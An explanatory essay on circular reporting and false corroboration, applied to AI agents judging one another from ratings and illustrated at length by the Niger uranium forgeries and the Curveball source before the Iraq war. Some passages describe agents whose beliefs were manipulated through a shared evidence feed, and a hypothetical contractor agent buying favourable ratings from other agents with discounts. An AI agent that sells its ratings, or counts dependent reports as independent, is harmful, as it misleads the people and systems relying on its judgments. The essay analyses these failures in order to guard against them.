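# Circular reporting and false corroboration as precedents for correlated testimony from AI agents

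## What is circular reporting, and when is agreement evidence?

Circular reporting occurs when a claim appears to come from several independent sources but actually comes from one. Most cases start with carelessness. Someone repeats a claim without saying where it came from, someone else repeats it from them, and a reader who sees both statements takes the second as confirmation of the first. Some people do it deliberately to make their own claims look widely supported. Intelligence services, newsrooms and scholars have all been misled by it, and the credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, made a closely related mistake before the 2008 financial crisis.

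AI agents can make the mistake too. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to carry out tasks such as buying, booking or writing code with little human supervision. Suppose a company's buying agent needs another agent, a contractor, to clean up a customer database. It finds ten ratings of the contractor, all favourable and each written by a different agent. These ratings may give the buying agent ten separate reasons to hire the contractor, only one, or none.

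Each rating is a *report*, meaning one statement of a claim by one witness, outlet, paper, rater or agent. The ten agents that wrote the ratings are *witnesses*, third parties whose reports the buyer uses to judge the contractor. A report's *source root* is the original observation, document or dataset from which it descends. A rating's root might be the log of a job the contractor did, and that log remains the root however many summaries and translations lie in between. An agent's *base model* is the trained language model it runs on, and agents with different names and owners may share one. The buyer wants to know the contractor's *reputation*, an estimate of how it will behave, built from direct experience and witnesses' reports. This buyer has never hired the contractor, so it has only the witnesses' reports.

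Ten reports are worth more than one if they are *independent*, meaning that their errors are unrelated, given the truth of the matter. Independent reports can still agree, as when ten competent witnesses all praise a good contractor because it is good. Among contractors that are in fact bad, two witnesses are independent if one wrongly praising a contractor makes the other no more likely to praise it. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, writes the condition as X ⊥ Z | Θ, where X and Z are the two reports and Θ is the truth they are about.

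*False corroboration* is agreement that a reader takes for confirmation although the agreeing reports are not independent.

### Five routes to false corroboration

False corroboration arises most simply when several reports repeat one source. For example, one agent hired the contractor and praised it, and nine others who never hired it read that rating and wrote their own. *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn’t Die* (Los Angeles Times, 2006) traced a series of seemingly separate intelligence reports about Iraq and uranium to one set of forged documents, and quoted an unnamed US official who described "the same bad information coming in different doors". Reports that repeat a source can also look independent. Bara imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default, each with a different and detailed argument, but all drawing on the same credit-rating report. A language model can easily produce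 such variants, since it can summarise, translate or criticise a text as often as anyone asks.

A claim can also circulate back to its author. The contractor's public profile describes it as reliable, a rating agent copies the description into a rating, and the contractor then cites the rating as outside confirmation. Something similar seems to have happened to Alex Haley, the American author of *Roots* (1976). He had grown up with a family story about an ancestor, Kunta Kinte, whom slavers had kidnapped near the Gambia River. He told the story to a group of Gambian experts, who looked for an oral historian able to confirm it. They found Kebba Fofana, who gave Haley an account strikingly like his own. After the book came out, critics concluded that Fofana had retold the story Haley himself had brought to the Gambia. This kind of false confirmation is especially likely to mislead the claim's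 author, who believes he has checked it with an outside source.

In the next case, ten agents each hire the contractor and inspect the finished database without copying one another. All ten run on the same base model, which tends to miss customers who appear twice under different spellings, so all ten pass the same bad work. Their error has a *shared cause*, meaning common data, a common method or common training that makes separate reports err together. Two measuring instruments on one faulty power supply can go wrong in the same way. Shared reading material can have the same effect as shared training. In an experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents drew on one feed of evidence, and acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50 per cent whether the group decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge.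 The judge had access to the original material, so access alone did not prevent this. Agents may give different explanations for a conclusion and still base it on the same unverified connection.

A shared incentive can make agents agree even when they have no common source or blind spot. The contractor offers a discount on the next job to every agent that leaves a favourable rating, and ten agents with separate experiences all leave one to get the discount.

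The last route is selecting only the witnesses who agree. It is the hardest of the five to detect from the ratings, because every witness may be honest, competent and independent. Suppose fifty agents have rated the contractor, each judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, and the marketplace displays only ten ratings, all favourable. About 35 of the fifty will have praised the contractor if it is good, and about 15 will have praised it by mistake if it is bad. Since there are usually at least ten favourable ratings in either case, the buyer usually sees the same page whether the contractor is good or bad.

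Strictly, "circular reporting" covers both the repetition of one source and the loop, in which one source's claim comes back through several channels and is mistaken for several sources. Some writers use the term only for the loop. It does not cover agreement caused by a shared cause, a shared incentive or selection, since each witness may then have made its own observation. This matters in practice because a safeguard against copying may do nothing when the witnesses never copied.

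*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on AI agents with long-term memory, uses "false corroboration" to describe an agent treating several summaries or search snippets as a consensus when they all derive from one source. In its proposed test, the system traces each claim back to its source roots and counts two claims as independent only if each has at least one accepted root and they share none. Ten web pages that derive from one document fail this test, however different their wording. The test detects repetition, and also loops if the record is complete. But it would count the claims of the ten agents with the shared blind spot as independent, because each agent has its own job log as its root.

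*Grading the Narrators* (2026) adapts to AI agents the method Muslim scholars used to grade the people who handed down hadith, the reported sayings and deeds of Muhammad. Its check compares the narrators' identities, upstream sources and model families. In control trials, it did not raise a claim's grade when the supporting chain shared a model family with the first chain or, in a separate control, when the two shared an upstream source. It therefore treats shared training as a sufficient reason to deny independence. But such a check can only compare attributes that somebody has recorded. Records can show that one report came from another, but they cannot prove that two reports have no hidden cause in common. Bara points out that separate datasets may sample the same population and that separate documents may depend on a common source nobody wrote down.

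### Two witnesses who both say yes

In a simple example, the buyer wants to know whether the contractor is reliable. Before reading anything, it thinks both answers are equally likely, so its odds are 1 to 1. Each witness is right with probability 0.7, so it says yes 70 per cent of the time if the contractor is reliable and 30 per cent of the time if the contractor is unreliable.

The buyer uses Bayes' rule to update its odds after a report, multiplying its previous odds by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of getting the report if the contractor is reliable, divided by the probability of getting it if the contractor is not. For the first yes, the ratio is 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, and the odds become 7 to 3, which is a probability of 0.70.

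Now the second witness also says yes. If it copied the first, it was certain to say yes once the first had, whatever the contractor is like. The ratio is 1 / 1, so the odds stay at 7 to 3 and the probability at 0.70.

If instead the second witness is independent, its yes has the same ratio as the first, 7/3, and the buyer multiplies again:

7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9

The odds are 49 to 9, which is a probability of 49/58, or about 0.845. For any accuracy p, the probability after two independent yeses is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

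The same steps extend to ten ratings. Bara works out the case of two reports, and the other rows below follow from the same arithmetic.

| Favourable ratings | Probability if all copy the first | Probability if all are independent | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.845 | 0.072 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.927 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.986 | 0.143 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.9998 | 0.150 |

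The risk that the contractor is unreliable is roughly 1 in 4,800 with ten independent witnesses, but 3 in 10 with ten copies of one witness.

Bought ratings are worse evidence than copied ones. A witness that would praise any contractor for the discount says yes with probability 1 whether or not the contractor is reliable, so each such rating has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten of them leave the buyer's probability that the contractor is reliable at 0.50, whereas ten copies of one honest rating still provide the evidence of that one rating. Selected ratings are nearly as weak as bought ones. In the marketplace with fifty raters, a bad contractor collects the ten favourable ratings it needs about 96 times in 100 and a good one practically always, so a buyer who knew how the page was put together would move only from 0.50 to about 0.51.

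There is no such single figure for a shared cause. The answer lies between full copying and full independence, depending on how strongly the shared cause drives the errors. Bara derives a formula for one version, in which several agents read the same source and each misreads it a little.

Agreement is evidence to the extent that the new report would have been less likely if the claim were false, *given the reports already in hand*. In Bara's definition, a new report Z adds nothing to the reports R that the reader has already accepted if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, which means that a reader who knows R learns nothing more about the truth Θ from Z. Bara calls such a report an "epistemic Sybil extension", after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. The definition does not depend on wording, identity or motive, so a copy adds nothing even if its author is honest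 and has rewritten every sentence.

### Why a reader cannot tell the two cases apart

The probability of reliability is 0.70 if the second witness copied the first and 0.845 if the two are independent, but the buyer sees the same two positive ratings in both cases. If company policy allows it to hire only when the probability exceeds 0.8, it should hire only if the witnesses are independent, which it cannot determine from the ratings.

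Bara proves that no way of interpreting the ratings avoids this problem. Any fixed rule that turns reports into a probability must give the same answer in both cases, because it receives the same input. The correct answers are 0.700 and 0.845, about 0.145 apart, so the rule must be wrong by at least 0.072 in at least one case. Always answering about 0.772 keeps the largest error as small as possible, but that answer is wrong by about 0.072 in both cases. Letting the rule choose its answer at random does not help, because the average error is still at least 0.072 in one of the cases.

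For two reports, the general formula for the unavoidable error is p(1 − p)(2p − 1) divided by 2(p² + (1 − p)²). The error is zero for witnesses who merely guess and for witnesses who are never wrong, and it peaks at about 0.075 when witnesses are right roughly three times in four. By the same argument, any single answer to ten favourable ratings must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases (last column of the table). For a buyer who cares about failures, the difference in probability understates the problem. If the buyer answers 0.85 and the ten ratings are copies, the true risk of a bad contractor is twice what it believes.

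The result assumes that the question has two possible answers, that the reader starts at even odds, and that both witnesses are equally accurate, with an accuracy the reader knows. It also assumes that the witnesses are either fully independent or one copies the other perfectly, and that the rule uses only their reports. Most of these assumptions just keep the arithmetic short. Starting odds of 2 to 1 would change the size of the gap but would not close it, and knowing the accuracy makes the reader's task easier, since in practice a buyer would have to estimate that too. The last assumption is the essential one. If the buyer also had a note saying that the second rating came from the first, it would return to 0.70, and the theorem would not apply.

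Readers do have some idea how common copying is, and they can use it to adjust their estimates. A buyer who thinks copying and independence equally likely before hearing the witnesses should answer about 0.753 after two yeses. This is closer to 0.70, the figure for copying, than to 0.845, the figure for independence, because copies always agree and independent witnesses of this accuracy agree only 58 per cent of the time, which makes agreement mild evidence of copying. Over many such purchases, 0.753 is right on average. For the contractor at hand, however, it is too high if one witness copied the other and too low if they were independent. A seller who can arrange for copies also has an incentive to make them more common than the buyer assumes.

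Similar wording is a clue of the same kind. Bara accepts that it can make a common origin more probable but not prove it, since two people who saw the same thing may describe it in nearly the same words, and reports from one source may be worded completely differently. In Bara's own trials with a language model, similar wording was a poor guide to whether texts shared an origin. A designer who relies on the reports alone must therefore risk either discarding a real second witness, by ignoring every report that might be a copy, or counting a copy as a second witness, by accepting every report that might be independent.

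The theorem concerns two reports about one contractor, but a marketplace that keeps its records may do better by comparing the same two witnesses across many contractors. Two independent witnesses who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree on ten contractors in a row only about once in 230 tries, so a long run of agreement is a reason to suspect copying, but not proof. Two independent witnesses who are each right 99 per cent of the time agree on 98 contractors in 100, and such a pair is hard to tell from a copying pair by the ratings alone. Shared errors help distinguish copying from skill. Independent witnesses with 70 per cent accuracy are both wrong about the same contractor 9 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a copying pair of the same accuracy. Errors that coincide more often than they would under independence are *correlated errors*, and counting them requires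 finding out how the contractors actually performed.

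## Does a report that depends on another add anything, and do people notice the dependence?

A second rating that merely copies the first gives the buyer no reason to change their estimate. But many dependent reports are more than copies. An agent may check another agent's rating against its own information about the contractor before repeating it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a report is evidence in its own right. The answer depends largely on what the second agent would have done if the first had been wrong.

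### Goldman's argument against counting followers

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who must choose between two experts who disagree on a subject he cannot judge. One method is to count how many other experts agree with each. Goldman objects with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers there are, their agreement seems to be worth no more than the guru's opinion alone.

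The guru's followers are as credible as he is, because they believe exactly what he believes. If he is right nine times in ten, so are they. Weighting each person by reliability would therefore count the guru's opinion again with every follower, so the credibility of each extra person is not enough to make numbers count.

Goldman's argument goes as follows, where X is the leader, Y is the follower and H is the claim.

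1. A hearer who learns that X believes H should multiply the odds of H by the likelihood ratio for X's belief.
2. A hearer who learns that Y believes H too should multiply again, by P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H).
3. If Y believes H whenever X does, whether or not H is true, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and so is the ratio.
4. The odds after hearing both are therefore the same as the odds after hearing X alone.

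Y's report can add no support even if Y doesn't repeat everything X says. Suppose Y repeats 80 per cent of X's true claims and 80 per cent of X's false ones. The second ratio is then 0.8 / 0.8, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds support only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways Y can meet this condition. Y may reach the claim without relying on X, as a second eyewitness or experimenter does. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections X never considered, and agree only after answering them. In both cases, Y might have rejected the claim even though X accepted it.

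A small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Goldman would not advise a layperson to side with creationists over evolutionary biologists even if there were more creationists, partly because he assumes creationists depend more on their opinion leaders.

### Followers who check

Some people who repeat a claim also check it. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) imagines a student, Chad, who copies his classmate Beth's answers in a logic exam but has a 50 per cent chance of finding and correcting any mistake of hers. His agreement adds some evidence because he might have disagreed. It would add none if he looked over the copied answers but would never change one.

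The same calculation works for the contractor. After one favourable rating, the buyer's odds that the contractor is reliable are 7 to 3. The second witness reads that rating and inspects the finished database. If it rejects half of the mistaken ratings and none of the correct ones, its agreement is twice as likely when the contractor is reliable, so the odds become 14 to 3, a probability of about 0.82. An independent witness with 70 per cent accuracy would have raised the probability to 0.845, only slightly more. A checker that caught more than four in seven mistaken ratings would raise it further than the independent witness.

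Other followers know nothing about the claim but can judge the person who made it. David Coady relies on this in his reply to Goldman, *When experts disagree* (2006), which argues that Goldman's principle is "not in general true" and that the formal argument for it relies on an "illegitimate assumption". Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection as being that Goldman treats the probabilities as fixed. But they measure how far the hearer should believe something given what he knows, and he may learn something about the leader from seeing who follows him. In Coady's example, if sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record accept her forecast, a stranger has more reason to accept it, even though none of them can forecast the weather.

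Suppose, for example, that half of all first witnesses are right 90 per cent of the time and the other half guess, so that a witness picked at random is right 70 per cent of the time. The buyer cannot tell which kind of witness rated the contractor, but a second agent can, and it repeats a rating only if the witness is reliable. The second agent has never examined the contractor, but when it repeats a favourable rating, the buyer learns that the witness is reliable, and the buyer's probability that the contractor is good rises from 0.70 to 0.90. A third agent that applied the same test would add nothing.

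This example shows that a pure follower can add support, as Coady claims. Goldman's inequality determines when a follower does so, and it holds here because, from the buyer's point of view, the second agent is more likely to repeat a favourable rating if the contractor is good (64 per cent) than if it is bad (17 per cent).

In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a more general objection, based on a distinction between autonomous and non-autonomous dependence. People who depend on a source autonomously assess its reliability, watch for evidence against the claim and compare the claim with what they already believe. Lackey argued that their agreement adds support even if their belief rests entirely on the source. People who depend on a source non-autonomously repeat the claim without these checks. She agreed that their agreement adds nothing, but thought that no special rule about dependence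 was needed to explain why. In her view, someone who would believe anything a source said is irrational, and so is not the equal of the other experts.

Barnett replies that this explanation works only if being someone's equal means being equally rational, since a parrot who copies a good source is just as accurate as the source. He also gives a case in which everybody is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken from its strut, while one woman, Dawn, judges it from its head movements. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody misapplies either. The millions say the chicken is male and Dawn says it is female. An onlooker should think the two answers equally likely, because two equally reliable methods have disagreed. Without Dawn, the onlooker should be 90 per cent confident that the chicken is male, however many people used the strut method.

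Barnett concludes that a second opinion depends completely on a first if a hearer who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This test covers shared causes as well as copying. It also explains what is right in Lackey's objection, since a follower who might have rejected the source is not fully predictable. If the buyer already knows that the second agent has vetted the first witness and trusts it, the second agent's repetition of the rating adds nothing. Any added support comes from the agent's favourable assessment of the witness, which the buyer would have had even if the agent had never rated the contractor.

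Certainty is too strict a test on its own, as Barnett acknowledges. Suppose Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can predict his answer with certainty, and he is right more often than not if Beth is reliable enough, but his answer adds nothing for anyone who has seen hers. Goldman's ratio gives the correct result here, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong. A witness can also depend on a group. Someone who adopts the majority view of three friends may be more accurate than any of them, but adds nothing for a hearer who already knows their views. Likewise, a buyer that has read all the ratings behind a marketplace's average score learns nothing new from the score.

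Coady extends his argument to rumours. People tend not to repeat stories they find implausible, so many people must have found a widespread rumour plausible, and he thinks that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts his argument about experts but not this one. A story can seem plausible to people because it fits false beliefs they share, as the blood libel did among antisemites in medieval Europe. If every hearer has the same prejudice, the judgment of a thousand hearers is no better than the judgment of one. Alexandra grants that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. But the people who pass them on usually care whether they are true, some of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. Where those conditions are absent, the number of people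 repeating a rumour is weak evidence that it is true.

### What several readers of one document are worth

Goldman's ratio shows whether a dependent report adds anything. In one common case, where several witnesses read the same document, a formula also shows how much it adds.

Suppose ten agents estimate the percentage of faulty records in the customer database, and all rely on the same inspection document. The document is somewhat wrong, and each agent misreads it a little in its own way. Bara models each report as the truth, plus the document's error, plus that agent's reading error. Averaging the reports reduces the reading errors, since some are too high and others too low, but not the document's error, which is the same in all ten.

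Let r be the document's share of the variance (the average squared error) of a single report. If the variance is 1 and r = 0.6, then 0.6 comes from the document and 0.4 from reading. The average of ten reports has a variance of

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

The average of n independent reports would have a variance of 1/n, which equals 0.64 when n is about 1.6. The ten reports are therefore worth about 1.6 independent ones. This is their *effective number*, the number of independent reports that would carry as much information. For m reports it is

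m / (1 + r(m − 1))

As m grows, the effective number approaches 1/r. With r = 0.6 it can never exceed about 1.7, however many agents read the document.

| Readers of one document | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.67 |

At r = 1 there is no reading error, every report is an exact copy, and the effective number is always 1, as in Goldman's case of the blind follower. At r = 0 the reports are independent and all count in full. Most readers fall in between. Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with two specialists who read the same new book and reach the same conclusion. On this view, the two together give a layperson more reason to believe the conclusion than either would alone. The formula also implies that the second specialist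 adds support, but at r = 0.6 the addition is only a quarter of an independent report.

A report based on a new document usually adds far more than another report based on a document already used. With r = 0.6, the tenth agent to read the same document adds about 0.01 to the effective number of independent reports, while a report based on a separate document with an unrelated error adds 1. Ten agents divided equally between two such documents count as about 2.9 independent reports, compared with 1.6 if they all read the same one.

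The limit is lower still if the readers also tend to make the same mistakes, as agents with the same base model may. In Bara's extended model, the shared part of the reading error counts towards r. If all the agents share half of the reading variance in the example, r rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the limit falls from 1.67 to 1.25.

The formula is exact only when the reports are equally reliable and their errors follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and are equally correlated for every pair. Favourable and unfavourable ratings do not meet these conditions, so for them the effective number is at best an approximation. The limit also assumes that readers know nothing relevant beyond the document. A reader who notices that the document contradicts the job log has added a second source root, and can correct an error that rereading the document would not remove. Bara points out that a language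 model asked only to paraphrase a report may also correct it using something it learned in training.

### Do people allow for a shared source?

People often don't notice when one report depends on another. Bara cites experiments in Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) as evidence that people systematically ignore correlation and count information from a common source more than once.

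Treating dependent reports as independent mainly leads to overconfidence. Bara simulated readers of a single document, with r = 0.5, and computed the range that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. When the calculation treated the reports as independent, the range contained the true value in 95 per cent of cases with one report, 69 per cent with eight and 38 per cent with 32. When it allowed for the shared document, the figure stayed at about 95 per cent however many reports there were. Bara built the dependence into the simulation, so these results measure the effect of ignoring it under the model, but not how often people ignore it.

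People may double count reports because they don't know the reports share a source, or because they know and still fail to discount them. Naming the source on each report addresses the first problem but not necessarily the second. Readers who do discount must still decide by how much. If the errors in ten reports from one document correlate at r = 0.6, the reports are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, so treating them as a single report is a fairly small mistake. At r = 0.1 they are equivalent to 5.3, and treating them as one discards most of the evidence.

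The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a hearer who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent until contrary evidence turns up. Goldman disagreed, because experts in one field often learn from the same person or group, even if they have never influenced each other directly, and a layperson can be expected to know that. He would allow some presumption of partial independence among scientists, because they habitually criticise one another's work. He also warned that an outsider will find it hard to detect a bias common to a whole discipline, since any other experts the outsider consults are likely to share it.

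## How did single sources pass for several in the intelligence on Iraq, and what changed afterwards?

Intelligence analysts often have to judge reports without knowing who supplied them, because the agency or country that passed on a report may have removed the original source's name. Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, analysts in Washington received several reports that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger and about a hundred that it had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Most of the Niger reports came from one set of forged documents, and nearly all the reports of mobile plants came from one man.

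In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies presented their joint view to policymakers in a formal summary called a National Intelligence Estimate. They wrote that Iraq had biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Both judgments were wrong. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out why, and its *Case Study* of Iraq, published in March 2005, traces the evidence from its sources into the estimate.

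### The Niger uranium reports

In the spring of 2001 the CIA heard rumours that 200 tons of nuclear material had vanished from two French-run mines in Niger. It investigated, found nothing missing and closed the case. That October a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. In February 2002 the same service sent what it called the "verbatim text" of a contract for 500 tons of yellowcake, lightly refined uranium ore.

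A week later the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) stated as fact, in the title of a report, that Niger had signed the agreement. According to the Los Angeles Times, the DIA had not assessed whether the information was credible. The foreign service sent a third report in March. A policymaker who read all of these reports had heard from two American agencies and a foreign service, but every report came from papers that Rocco Martino, a former Italian spy, was trying to sell.

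Some analysts thought the contract had outside support because it fitted earlier reporting that an Iraqi ambassador had been arranging a trip to Niger in 1999. That reporting may well have been independent of the forgeries, but it concerned only a trip. A forger who knew about the trip would have used it too, so the match did little to distinguish a real contract from a fake one.

The papers themselves reached the US government by another route. In October 2002 Martino offered them to Elisabetta Burba, a reporter for the Italian magazine *Panorama*, for about $18,000. Her editor told her to ask American officials whether the papers were genuine, and she gave copies to the US embassy in Rome a few days after the agencies published their estimate. The State Department passed the papers to CIA officers, who did not keep copies or send them to headquarters, because the embassy had already forwarded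 them to the State Department. That month the State Department's intelligence bureau warned the other agencies that it doubted the documents. The CIA's weapons analysts got copies only months later.

In late November a West African businessman telephoned a US Navy investigator in Marseille. He said that 20 barrels of yellowcake from Niger were in a warehouse in Cotonou, the port in neighbouring Benin, awaiting shipment to Iraq. It is unclear whether his story was connected with Martino's papers, but anyone who had read the earlier reports could easily have taken it as further confirmation.

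Intelligence agencies also answered requests for new evidence with old reports. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the agencies for further evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA's weapons analysts sent a paper about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in several African countries and did not mention the doubts about the documents. The National Security Council and the office of the secretary of defense made similar requests and received replies drawn from the original reporting. Each reply had a recent date, although nobody had observed anything new.

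The Niger claim also helped to produce agreement between agencies. Most of them based their nuclear judgment on Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for enriching uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's centrifuge experts, considered this unlikely. But it joined the majority in concluding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and it was the only agency to rely on the Niger reports for that conclusion. Its vote therefore depended in part on forged papers, although it looked like a second opinion because the department had rejected the majority's main evidence. The department's representative later conceded to the WMD Commission that the department had not wanted to come out before the war and say that Iraq was not rebuilding.

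### Why first-hand checks did not stop the claim

In February 2002, after Vice President Dick Cheney had asked about the alleged deal, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former US ambassador to Gabon, to Niger, where he had served early in his career. A former prime minister told him that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state and would have known of one. *Niger Uranium* (Cirincione, 2004) reports that the serving US ambassador, a Marine Corps general and Wilson all concluded that a deal was highly unlikely. A French-led consortium controlled both mines and sold the uranium to its members before it was mined. The alleged deal was for 500 tons, about a sixth of a year's production. State Department analysts noted that moving the cargo would take 25 large trucks and a journey of at least 1,000 miles to the sea.

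French intelligence checked both the papers and the mines. Martino had offered to sell it the file for $100,000 earlier in 2002. When the CIA asked about Niger again in the middle of the year, the French noticed that the questions matched details in Martino's documents. French technicians examined the papers and immediately concluded that they were forgeries. A team of five or six investigators went to Niger and found no evidence of a sale. The French sent another team to Africa after the telephone call to Marseille. An American defence attaché visited the Cotonou warehouse in December and saw what appeared to be only bales of cotton.

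The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog, received copies of the documents from Washington in February 2003. Jacques Baute, who led its work on Iraq, searched the web for a reference in a letter from Niger's president. The letter was dated 2000 but cited the constitution of 1965, although Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. Baute later said he had been trying to catch the Iraqis and only then began to ask whether the papers were real. He and his staff found many more wrong names, dates and titles. One paper referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA had noticed this error in March 2002. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the documents were not authentic, and the invasion began about two weeks later.

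The earlier checks had so little effect partly because the claim changed. By September 2002 the American and British governments were mostly stating that Iraq had *sought* uranium, which could be true even if the reported sale had fallen through or been invented. An investigator in Niger could establish that no uranium was missing, but could hardly rule out that an Iraqi had ever asked for any. Wilson's findings even gave some support to this weaker claim. The former prime minister had met an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", and had taken this to mean that the Iraqis wanted yellowcake. He let the subject drop because of the UN sanctions on Iraq.

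The checks also left the original reports in circulation. Wilson's findings became another report in the file, with a sensible warning that his sources might have wanted to influence the US government, but the DIA had passed on the contract with no such warning. The CIA did not recall the foreign service's three reports until April 2003. That recall did not cover the Navy's report about the warehouse, which the DIA was still citing in June, six months after the attaché's visit. The French had returned the forgeries to Martino, leaving him free to offer them to Burba.

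The Los Angeles Times also blames the Pentagon's and the White House's eagerness for evidence that supported a war. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. Both may be right, since officials can keep a claim in circulation by choosing which reports to repeat, without asking any analyst to change a judgment. In October 2002 the White House removed the uranium claim from a presidential speech at the CIA's request. The claim returned in Bush's State of the Union address in January 2003, attributed to the British government. According to the Commission, nobody in the intelligence agencies asked the White House to remove it from that speech.

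### Did the British have a separate source?

The British government had itself stated in September 2002 that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. It stood by that statement after the IAEA exposed the forgeries. Prime Minister Tony Blair said in July 2003 that the evidence came from "separate intelligence", and British officials said they had more than one source and had not seen the forged documents until March 2003. In 2004 the Butler Review, an official British inquiry, called the statement "well-founded".

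The separate intelligence seems to have concerned a visit to Niger by Iraqi officials in 1999. According to Cirincione's summary of the Review, British agencies judged in 2000 that the visitors might have discussed uranium, because it made up three-quarters of Niger's exports, Iraq had bought it there before, and there were other signs that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear programme. That judgment predates Martino's known attempts to sell his papers, so it probably did have a different original source. But that source supports only the visit, and the agencies inferred that uranium might have been discussed.

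British agencies obtained further evidence in 2002, and its origin is much less clear. Martino told an Italian newspaper that Italy's spy service had sent his file to the British and wanted to conceal its part in the affair. Italian authorities have denied any role in forging or distributing the papers. British officials said they first saw the documents in March 2003, but that does not settle where the 2002 evidence came from, because an agency can rely on reports based on a forgery without seeing the forgery itself. The CIA, for example, had received three reports based on the papers before Burba brought copies to the embassy.

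After discarding the forgeries, the British and the Americans judged the remaining evidence differently. In June 2003 the CIA told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad. But it had not seen the British intelligence, because the British had refused to share it. After the war the Iraq Survey Group, the CIA-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium after 1991. This counts against the British claim but doesn't show that the claim came from Martino, since independent evidence can also lead to a wrong conclusion.

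### Curveball and his supposed corroborators

The biological weapons case involved far more reports but hardly any more sources. In November 1999 an Iraqi arrived in Munich and asked for asylum. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service that he was a chemical engineer and that Iraq had mobile plants for producing biological agents. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), he spoke English and Arabic, the Germans translated his statements into German, and the DIA translated the German into English and sent it to the CIA and other agencies. Between January 2000 and September 2001 the DIA distributed almost 100 reports from him under the code name Curveball.

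Before the October 2002 estimate, the agencies had written that Iraq *could* have biological weapons. The estimate stated with "high confidence" that Iraq *had* them, and attributed the information about mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources", of which there were four.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of them |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated and recalled them in May 2004 |
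| A second asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | The source contradicted it in October 2003, but the DIA had not recalled it by March 2005 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1, in 2002 | The DIA declared the source a fabricator in May 2002 but left the report in circulation |
| A fourth source | 1 | The published account gives few details |

By the arithmetic of the contractor example, four independent witnesses would raise a reader's confidence from 50 to about 97 per cent, but four fabricators would leave it at 50. A reader could not tell from the phrase "multiple sensitive sources" which of these cases applied.

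The phrase misled people inside the CIA too. The head of the division that dealt with German intelligence told the WMD Commission that a German official had warned him in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator. He passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed there were other streams of reporting. Two senior officials in the CIA's operations directorate were also unaware of how much depended on Curveball. The division chief said he later repeated his concerns to the CIA's director and deputy director, but both denied that he had.

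At a meeting in 2001, all the participating intelligence services judged the core of Curveball's reporting reliable. But at least one allied service was receiving his reports, and by April 2002 it had told the CIA that parts of his behaviour were typical of a fabricator. Its official backing was therefore a judgment about the same source and could not count as independent corroboration.

Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre had also looked for support outside the human sources. Satellite images and other technical intelligence confirmed that places Curveball described existed. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". American contractors reproduced the design he described and found that it worked. One CIA officer objected that the matching locations showed only that Curveball had been there, not that anyone made biological weapons there. The contractors'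 test was similarly limited, since a trained engineer could describe a workable plant that nobody had built. Curveball would probably have passed each check even if he was lying, so passing was weak evidence that he was telling the truth.

Stronger evidence against his account had come in 2001, when two foreign services noticed that images of one site showed a wall across the route he said the mobile plants used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall might be a temporary structure put up to deceive satellites. Iraq had hidden a large nuclear programme from them before the 1991 Gulf War, so they were inclined to read missing evidence as concealment. This shared assumption caused errors across the agencies.

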